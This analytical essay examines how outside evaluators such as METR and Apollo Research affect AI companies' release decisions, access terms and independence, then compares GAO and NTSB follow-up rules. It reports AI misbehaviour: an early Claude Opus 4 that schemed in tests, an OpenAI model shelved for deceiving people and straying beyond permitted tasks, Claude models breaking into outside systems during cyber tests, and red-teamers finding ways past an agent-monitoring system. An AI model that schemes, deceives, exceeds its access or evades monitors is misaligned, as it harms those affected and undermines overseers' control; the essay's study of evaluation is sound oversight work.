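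METR's March 2026 review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 left more evidence of an effect. METR (2026) asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and got answers. It reviewed the 11 February version of the report and then a revised 3 March version, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the revised one. METR's questions probably led to some of the revisions, though Anthropic's staff may have wanted others anyway.

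METR was much more critical in its 8 May 2026 review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. It found that the staff survey was weak and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

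METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but rejected the report's argument for it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because people had already been using Opus 4.6 for some time, METR had tested it, and nobody had publicly reported that it was automating research in any important field.

Anthropic planned changes to the text of its risk report in response to METR's review. METR took these into account in an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but still found the evidence inadequate. Since both sides agreed that the risk was very low, Anthropic had no reason to treat the model differently, and there is no sign that it did.

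METR's criticism may have had a larger effect a few months later. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's policy since February. The new threshold depends on how much AI is accelerating progress, the possibility METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking. The confidential version also contained some of the early indicators METR had asked for. If METR's advice caused either change, that matters far more than a corrected survey count, because it influenced what the company measures or when it has to act.

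But Anthropic's 2025 policy already had a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, so METR did not introduce the idea. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's main systems. A company in that position would probably have started measuring its models' effect on research without being told to.

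In October 2026 METR reviewed another part of the August report, on the danger that models would pursue aims their developers did not intend. This time the documented changes of wording were to METR's own review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that METR made minor edits after feedback from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions. A more important change came two months before METR published, when Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

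### Methods: the gpt-oss review

OpenAI had an unusual reason to want criticism of its tests before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Once people have downloaded a model, the company can't withdraw it or add safeguards, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers. OpenAI's staff retrained gpt-oss as a hostile user might, then checked whether it had reached the level of biological or cyber ability that the company classes as High in its safety framework.

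OpenAI sent the reviewers records of the model's test runs and details of the retraining, and asked for structured recommendations. OpenAI's system card for gpt-oss names the reviewers as METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It adopted nine of the 12 they marked as highly urgent, and explained why it declined the other three. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting and replaced an outdated virology test.

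OpenAI acted on 75% of the recommendations that the reviewers labeled urgent and 20% of the rest. The labels may have helped it decide what to do in the few weeks available. The urgent recommendations may also have been better ideas, or OpenAI's staff may already have been planning some of them. OpenAI did not act on half of the recommendations overall, but a company that adopted every suggestion from three separate reviewers would probably not be considering them carefully.

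This is the best-documented case of an outside assessment changing what an AI company did. OpenAI listed its decisions when it released the model, and that October METR published its own account of its recommendations and OpenAI's response. Each could have objected if the other had exaggerated.

The retrained model did not reach the High level, and OpenAI released gpt-oss. The reviewers' improvements to the tests could still have been valuable. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the model was too dangerous to release, and that the original tests would have caught a dangerous model 60% of the time. OpenAI would then have had a 4% chance of releasing a dangerous model by mistake. If the reviewers' changes raised the detection rate to 80%, that chance would have fallen to 2%. The review would have halved the risk, but in most cases the public would have seen the same release on the same day.

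### Safeguards: attacks on the monitoring systems

AI companies use automated systems to monitor their own AI agents and flag bad behaviour. In 2026 one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system and found a number of new flaws. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a summary of the exercise, which covered the system as it stood up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

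A METR staff member had also spent three weeks doing similar work at Anthropic in March, and likewise found several new flaws. CAISI's earlier work on ChatGPT Agent is another example.

Security flaws are probably the easiest kind of finding for a company to act on. A working attack needs little interpretation, and the company can fix the flaw without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. A team is also already responsible for maintaining the system. It is easier than usual to credit outsiders with the change, too. If OpenAI's staff had known about the flaws, they would presumably have fixed them already, so the outsiders at least brought the repair forward.

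The effect is still limited, because OpenAI could repair every flaw the testers found without changing its larger decision about how much freedom to give its agents. An assessor who thought the agents had too much freedom would find it much harder to persuade the company.

### Releases: Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025, Apollo Research, a British organisation that checks whether models deceive people, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in situations designed to show whether it would scheme to achieve a goal. Apollo found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic against using that version inside or outside the company. This is the strongest advice any evaluator is known to have given before a release. Anthropic published it in the system card for the finished model.

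Anthropic did not release the early version. It kept training the model and released a later version as Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The company did what Apollo recommended, but it might well have done so anyway, because companies make many intermediate versions of a model and release few of them. Anthropic's own testers had also found early versions far too willing to follow harmful instructions. The company connected Apollo's results with this fault, which it said it had since largely corrected.

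Apollo's advice may have made Anthropic's staff take the fault more seriously or check the correction more carefully, but the published account doesn't show whether it did. It also doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if Apollo had objected to the finished model a week before launch. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a recommendation that many companies would have preferred to keep private.

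No clear case of a delay turns up elsewhere. In its account of its outside testing, OpenAI promises to explain how the tests "have shaped deployment decisions", but it doesn't name a release that they postponed or prevented. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, possibly around the time of the outside review, but OpenAI has not said that the reviewers asked for the delay. The American government later delayed Anthropic's Fable 5, but a government can give orders, so that episode is weak evidence of whether companies act on advice.

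If outside assessments had often delayed releases, somebody would probably have mentioned it, because companies like to show that they take outside testing seriously and a delayed release would be the best evidence they could offer. Some delays could still be secret, since evaluators often cannot publish without a company's permission, and a company that had moved a launch date on an outsider's advice might not want to announce it.

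### August to November 2026: Anthropic's threshold

A seemingly larger success came in the autumn of 2026, when a company said it had not crossed a threshold, an outside evaluator said it plausibly had, and the company said within a week that it had crossed it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Anthropic's revised safety framework takes effect |
| 12 August | METR staff start work at Anthropic |
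| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its risk report, putting the speed-up from AI below a factor of two |
| 26 October | Anthropic files to sell shares to the public |
| 29 October | METR's staff finish |
| First week of November | An amended filing says Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic dates its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which says that model has not met the threshold |
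| 10 November | A second amended filing says Anthropic has met it |

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions in the July policy. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the acceleration, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

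According to the August report, the company had not reached this point, but SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The report covered models up to 15 July and came out when METR's staff had been at the company for only two days.

### How METR got its estimate

METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The main public measurement uses an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen in two periods:

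acceleration = yearly rise in score since October 2025 / yearly rise in score from March 2024 to October 2025

METR calculated an acceleration of 1.9, which would mean, for example, that scores that had been rising by 10 points a year began rising by 19. The result depends a good deal on the method of calculation.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
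| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it allows for errors in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The overall judgement also rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and the METR team was not unanimous.

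METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. On the simplest calculation, if AI supplied 80% of a doubling, it alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

These numbers are close enough to two that people could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, thought it had. But METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained before AI helped much. METR noted that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow for part of that period. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% above the rate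 METR used, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. METR said only that it was "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed the early-warning threshold, which seems about right.

### Why the dates don't prove influence

Anthropic's own estimates were already rising before METR published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the company's system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A later card, for a Haiku model, put it at about 1.7, and including Anthropic's newest unreleased models raises it to about 1.9. Anthropic could therefore see from its own estimates, without an outside assessment, that the speed-up was approaching 2.

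Anthropic also based its declaration on what it expected rather than on the past progress that METR had measured. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the declaration, Anthropic wrote that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", as Zinner notes. Anthropic could still make the declaration because either an observation or an expectation can trigger the policy.

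METR's work may have changed what Anthropic expected. But Anthropic had produced the data itself, including forecasts of how a future model would perform, which it showed to METR. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His statement doesn't show whether he had held those views for months or came to them while talking to METR's staff.

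The share offering gave Anthropic another reason to act, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about important risks. Its lawyers therefore had a strong motive to bring the filing up to date before the sale. They might have insisted on the declaration even if METR had never visited. Or they might have insisted on it because METR had just said in public that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold in July, which an investor could later quote in court. In that case METR influenced the declaration through the lawyers.

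The declaration's timing is only weak evidence that METR influenced it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer who has not looked at any dates thinks there is a 30% chance that METR had influence. If it did, the chance of a declaration within a week of METR's report might be 50%. If it did not, the chance might still be 30%, because the estimates were approaching two and the share offering was under way. The declaration then comes within a week in 36% of all possible cases, made up of 15% in which METR has influence and 21% in which it does not. After learning that the declaration did come within a week, the observer should raise the chance of influence from 30% to about 42%, which is still less likely than not.

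METR may also have influenced Anthropic in ways the dates don't show. Its staff were in the building from August and talked to the researchers who were thinking about the same question. If those conversations changed anyone's mind in September, the new view would appear as Anthropic's own well before 5 November. An internal forecast from early August would help settle whether this happened, particularly if it included the date the company expected to reach two.

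METR's influence on other outsiders is much clearer. Lifland and colleagues, who include Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, revised their forecasts within a week. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would arrive before 2029. After reading METR's report, all of them expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. These people gave their views from before and after the report and explained why they had changed, in much more detail than Anthropic has.

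### A release stopped by the company's own tests

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

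OpenAI gave up a planned flagship release in a very competitive market because of what its own tests had found. No outside assessor is known to have brought about a decision of this kind. OpenAI was under some outside pressure at the time. Two days after the Reuters story, METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such pressure may have led OpenAI to apply its own standards more strictly, but the published reasons for shelving the model all come from internal tests.

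### Why inside evidence might win

A company's staff usually see a problem before outsiders do, because they can test a model throughout its training, while outsiders tend to start testing near the end. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee, and ran only a few tests itself.

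Outside assessors who arrive after internal testing have fewer problems left to find. Suppose ten of a company's models are unfit for release. Its staff catch eight before any outsider sees them, outsiders catch one of the remaining two, and the company stops all nine. Internal tests would then have stopped eight releases and outside assessment only one, even though the company acted on every finding. A low number of releases stopped by outsiders is therefore weak evidence that companies ignore them.

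Companies also often have better evidence. In August Anthropic privately put its acceleration at just below two times. Mowshowitz recalls that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An executive who had trusted those outsiders over the company's staff would have been further from the answer METR eventually reached. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that even in METR's unusually deep assessment, the evaluators could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Outsiders can still find things that staff miss, such as the flaws in the monitoring systems and the miscounted survey answer, but they seem to do best when they examine one narrow question closely.

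Finally, companies may prefer evidence simply because it is theirs. OpenAI judged Astra against standards it had written, using tests it had designed, and could present the decision as proof that its standards worked. If an outsider had found the same faults, the company would have had to admit that its staff had missed them. In the experiments on advice, people gave too little weight even to advisers who were as accurate as they were, which suggests that the source of evidence matters. Internal results also go to the people who decide whether a model is ready, and an outsider's report may not.

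The Astra case can't separate these explanations, because OpenAI's evidence was inside evidence in every sense. But early timing can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI abandoned the model shortly before its planned release, about when outsiders normally test one. Even a late finding can therefore stop a launch if the company takes it seriously enough.

Ownership is the explanation that reflects worst on the companies, but there is little evidence for it. A proper test would need a case in which an outsider found a serious fault in a finished model that the company's own staff had approved, and no public case fits. Apollo objected to an early version of Claude Opus 4 that had faults Anthropic's staff already knew about. In May 2026, METR rejected Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion. Outsiders also showed OpenAI holes in its monitoring that its staff had missed. OpenAI says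 it fixed the important ones, but doing so didn't require it to give up a launch.

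## Does working closely with a company cost an assessor its independence?

An evaluator can say little about an unreleased AI model without the company's help. The company has to provide the model, allow enough time and answer questions honestly. Many of these assessments are voluntary, so the company can usually withdraw this help. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back therefore has a reason to avoid offending the company, much as intelligence managers before the Iraq war had a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

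### What more access lets an evaluator conclude

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, which combine access to the model with information about it.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | The model's answers, sometimes its written reasoning, and minimal information | Whether ordinary testing reveals a danger | A minor update or a low-risk model |
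| AL2 (grey-box) | A partial view inside, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and substantial information | How capable the model is, more precisely, and where its weak points are | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information | The most accurate estimate of the risk | A release that depends on the result |

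More access matters most when the evaluator finds nothing wrong. One convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but finding no danger proves little if the tests were weak. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. If black-box tests catch five of them, 95 models pass, and about 5% of those are dangerous. If white-box tests catch nine, 91 models pass, and about 1% of those are dangerous. A company with a safe model should want to give more access, because passing the tests will then be stronger evidence that the model is safe.

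Evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations take more than 20 working days. More time also reduces false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a test that gives a surprising result before they report it.

Evaluators with access to a company's systems and information could leak trade secrets or, if they work for several companies, accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising them also takes staff time and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. But the more secrets evaluators see, the more reason the company has to control what they publish.

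### Who controls what the evaluator publishes

OpenAI's right to approve what its outside testers publish matters most before a launch, because one of its sample contracts treats an unreleased model's outputs as confidential. A tester who finds a serious danger before launch can tell OpenAI but can't warn the public without its permission, even though a warning would be most likely to affect the release at that stage.

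The restrictions loosen later. Once the public can use a model, the contract no longer counts it as non-public, although OpenAI must still approve publication. In another sample contract, most confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI has approved reports on GPT-5 by METR and the security firm Irregular, and on an earlier model, o1, by Apollo. Outsiders can see these reports, but they can't tell whether OpenAI blocked others.

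Anthropic had similar power over METR's October 2026 review of its argument about misaligned models. It could veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it did neither. But even an unused veto can affect a report, because the evaluators know about it while they write.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of the company. But METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material, so readers know that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

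Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls turning private evidence into public conclusions "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. The term applies when a report says only that private facts make the risk look acceptable, but not when it gives a figure readers can't check, since they then need only believe that the evaluator isn't lying.

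The right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets readers see how much they are missing, though it doesn't show whether the company was justified in withholding the material. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February risk report, METR noted that the company's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, but did not assess whether Anthropic should have kept that evidence private.

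### Payment and free computing

METR doesn't need the companies' money. In August 2026, it reported commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months. It took no payment for the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models. METR used them mostly to analyse data.

METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that fell out with METR could therefore disrupt more of its work than a single assessment. METR could presumably buy tokens for public models, but it can't buy access to unreleased models.

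OpenAI's rules don't allow any payment to testers, in money or free use of its models, to depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, but a paid tester may still worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh. A reader of Buck Shlegeris's post compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and, in the reader's account, stayed quiet about Enron's fraud to avoid losing a big client. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning, but said that his organization, Redwood, was mostly not in this position because it could survive losing its official relationships with AI companies, though that would be a setback.

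### What METR gave up to run its pilot

METR's pilot assessment of AI agents inside four companies, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, shows what an evaluator may concede to get access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning, and gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report on the industry.

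The companies had no right to approve the public report. This gave METR more independence than some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The companies got a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

But any company could leave without being named at any time before it approved the use of its private information. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst practices had left after reading its private report, the public report would have described the other four as if they were the whole group. Nobody outside can tell whether anything like this happened. But some companies might have refused to join without the option to leave unnamed, and then METR would have learned nothing about them.

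METR stood by its findings, but it was unusually open about how its need for good relationships with companies had affected its choices. It had offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and had set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It disclosed redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgment was subjective.

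Leaving out a weak and marginal accusation is reasonable whatever the evaluator's relationship with the company. The other concessions matter more. A customer or regulator would want to know which company had the worst safeguards, and publishing comparisons would pressure that company to improve. But Shlegeris points out that publishing them would also make companies less willing to share information.

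METR also restricts what its staff may say. Its confidentiality policy tells them to base comments about AI companies only on public information and to avoid sweeping statements about any company. Companies would hardly trust METR with their secrets without such rules, but the rules also prevent some of the people best able to compare the companies from saying what they think.

### Anthropic's terms since October 2026

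On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff could use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and had company hardware and a place to work. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

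Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted this arrangement because some of the evidence about its models could help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators would see that evidence and publish what they could of it, along with their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who are experts in testing advanced models, own no shares in the company they assess, and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

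METR easily meets the financial condition. It less clearly meets the operational one, because its staff were using Anthropic's equipment, office and tokens. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

| Arrangement | Could the company block the report? | What could it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sample contracts, published in 2025 | Yes, by refusing approval | Anything confidential |
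| METR's pilot, early 2026 | No, but it could withdraw from the pilot | Its own non-public information |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | Yes | Anything |
| Anthropic's new terms for METR, October 2026 | Reportedly not | Certain sensitive findings |

Losing the veto matters because a company that can only redact secrets cannot suppress an unwelcome conclusion. But the company still chooses whom to invite, and if several evaluators compete for access, it could replace a harsh one with a friendlier one. Having several evaluators could also expose a lenient one, provided they examine the same questions and publish enough to compare. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would let a second team check the first team's results.

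### The case for closeness

Supporters of close assessment argue that it produces findings companies can act on. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which presents the companies' view, says that reviews of methods are most valuable early, while the company can still change its tests. It also says that reviews of a company's whole safety argument work best if the assessor and the company have time to discuss problems and revise. OpenAI's changes to its gpt-oss experiments support this view.

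Opening its records to METR also helped Anthropic find a security incident it had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but had left out some relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and that they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

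This is good evidence that outside access can change what a company does, because Anthropic itself reported the unflattering sequence of events. Preparing the transcripts for METR exposed a gap in the company's search before METR had drawn any conclusions from them. Anthropic might later have found what it had missed anyway, but an evaluator working only from public information would not have prompted this search.

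Access can help the public too. Brinsa notes that METR suggested Anthropic's public August risk report would have told readers more if it had described the speed-up as "roughly two" rather than "less than two". METR could make this correction only because it had also seen the confidential version, which was less certain.

Evaluators who don't work closely with a company have to decide what to assume when it discloses little. AI Lab Watch, which rated companies from outside, originally gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little. According to Buck Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. If the site had guessed that Google's security was better than its disclosures suggested, it would have rewarded the company for saying little.

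### The case that closeness softens findings

Critics can point to a comment on METR's own account of its pilot, from a reader who thought the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That may be less true now that Anthropic has publicly promised independent assessment, since losing METR would embarrass the company. But if the relationship ended, METR would still lose its access to the models, while Anthropic could turn to another evaluator.

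In its published reviews of May and November 2026, METR openly disagreed with Anthropic about automated research, which is evidence against the charge that it has become unwilling to criticize companies. But in both reviews METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, so Anthropic could accept the criticism without withdrawing a model. There is no public case of a much harder test, in which METR tells a company that a finished flagship model is too dangerous to release, then publishes that view if the company releases it anyway.

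METR's admissions don't show how much working closely with the company has softened its findings. METR's staff can report the claims they decided to leave out, but not the questions they never thought to ask because they had come to see the company's assumptions as normal. Working in the company's offices for months probably makes them more likely to miss questions this way, but it also makes it easier to notice when the company's official account doesn't match what its employees say.

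There is stronger evidence that working closely with a company helps evaluators change small things inside it than that it has seriously distorted their conclusions. But evidence of changes is easier to collect, because a company can announce that it fixed a flaw, while readers can't tell from a finished report whether its wording was softened.

### Influence inside the company and outside it

An evaluator can influence a company by persuading its staff, or by giving regulators, investors and the public a reason to put pressure on it. It can persuade staff without publishing anything. Redactions didn't affect Anthropic's managers, who already had the evidence, but people outside the company can act only on what they are allowed to see.

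Outsiders can still learn a lot from a redacted report. On the day METR published its report, Scripps News carried an Associated Press story that gave the report's main estimate. This may be enough for a politician to ask questions or an investor to worry. But a regulator who wanted to restrict Anthropic's training would probably have to defend the decision against the company's lawyers, and would need more than METR's opinion to do so.

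Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. She works at METR but was giving her own view. She thinks nobody yet knows enough about the risk of losing control of AI for evaluators to simply certify that a company is safe. Scientists outside the companies need to be able to examine the evidence and reach their own conclusions, especially since they have less to gain from rapid progress than company employees do. Publishing evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient one.

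Cotra's other reason is that companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Redactions can block this learning. Anthropic said it made the November redactions because the material could speed up other developers. This is a serious concern, since faster competitors could increase the danger. But some of the redacted evidence might have helped those competitors recognise how quickly their own research was accelerating.

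Cotra cited METR's August investigation of the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as a model, though METR had not published its prompts or code. She wrote that a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could. Readers of the November report could not do this, even though METR's staff had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Deeper access had given METR more evidence, but Anthropic would not let it share much of that evidence.

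Private advice may also have more influence when it could be published. A manager inclined to ignore an evaluator has more reason to listen if the disagreement will become public. Apollo's advice against using an early version of Claude Opus 4 is public because Anthropic chose to put it in a system card. Under OpenAI's sample contract, an evaluator whose similar advice the company ignored would need OpenAI's written approval to publish that fact.

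## Do agreed thresholds and duties to respond make assessments count?

An AI company that ignores an evaluator's advice seldom has to explain why. Some official bodies are in a stronger position because the law requires the people they advise to reply. Two American examples are the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. Neither can force an agency to follow its recommendations, but agencies eventually follow most of them.

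### What happens to a recommendation

After GAO publishes a recommendation to an agency, the agency's head has 180 days to report in writing to GAO and several congressional committees on what the agency has done about it. GAO checks on progress at least once a year and posts the results in a public database. It also writes to the heads of most departments about the unfinished recommendations it considers most important, and sent 31 of these letters in fiscal year 2025.

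GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* says agencies had carried out 77% of its recommendations after five years, just short of its 80% target. The previous year's figure was 70%, but that was after only four years. GAO's older data suggest that a fifth year adds about four percentage points, which would account for most of the increase. The four-year rate was 77% as recently as 2022. GAO says agencies need more time because the problems have become more complex and often involve several agencies.

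The NTSB's rules are stricter. According to PolicyRisk, a website that reproduces federal law, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing to each recommendation. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the reply, and the secretary reports to Congress every year on the recommendations the department has refused or not finished. NTSB staff analyse the replies, and board members approve a verdict on whether each is acceptable.

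NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* says the agency closed 113 recommendations that year because the recipient had done enough, and 12 even though the recipient had not, a success rate of 90%. These totals seem to count a recommendation once for each organisation that received it. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page counts each recommendation once and gives 67 and 9, a rate of 88%.

| Recommendations | Share carried out |
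|---|---|
| GAO, all agencies, after five years | 77% |
| GAO, cybersecurity, made since 2010 | About 84% |
| NTSB, closed in 2025, all recipients | 90% (113 of 125) |
| NTSB, closed in 2025, transport department agencies and Coast Guard | 84% (36 of 43) |
| NTSB, closed in 2025, Federal Aviation Administration | 60% (9 of 15) |
| GAO, priority recommendations to the Treasury, after about a year | 12% (4 of 34) |

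The NTSB's rates leave out recommendations that are still open. At the end of 2025, the transport department's agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations where the NTSB considered their response unacceptable. They had satisfactorily completed 36 that year. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take more than five years. The cybersecurity figure (GAO, 2026) has the opposite problem, because agencies have had up to 15 years to carry out the oldest recommendations.

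### Are the recommendations easy?

GAO normally shows an agency a draft before publishing, so officials can argue against recommendations they dislike. The NTSB tries to write recommendations that are "actionable, effective, and measurable". Both practices are sensible, but they probably raise the success rate of recommendations by removing some that agencies would have refused.

However, some of the easiest changes never become recommendations. After a commuter train caught fire near Philadelphia in February 2025, the railway talked to NTSB investigators and issued a new emergency procedure for its control centre. The NTSB counted 356 "safety actions" in 2025, a category that includes early fixes like this one. Its success rate excludes them, which makes the rate look lower.

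There is better evidence that agencies are slower to act on the recommendations that matter most. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) reports that the Treasury carried out four of 34 priority recommendations in about a year. According to Legis1, the Education Department completed one of eight between two of GAO's letters. Both rates are about 12%. If agencies completed 12% of the remaining recommendations each year, they would finish a little under half in five years, well short of 77%. Two departments are a small sample, and slow progress is unsurprising because GAO chooses these recommendations partly for not having been acted on yet. But GAO also chooses them because they could save large sums or prevent fraud, so delays in carrying them out cost the most.

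Cost is a common reason for delay. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that agencies eventually adopt most NTSB recommendations, but that hundreds wait for years while officials debate whether the safety benefits justify the cost. Recommendations may stall even after a notorious accident. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB made 50 more when its investigation ended in January 2026. Six months later, Homendy (2026) was still calling for action on those 50 in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*.

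Some successes also come too slowly to be much of a guide for AI, because a company may replace an AI model several times in a year. In 2016 GAO recommended minimum opening hours for the call centres that help people with student loans, but the Education Department did not introduce them until October 2024.

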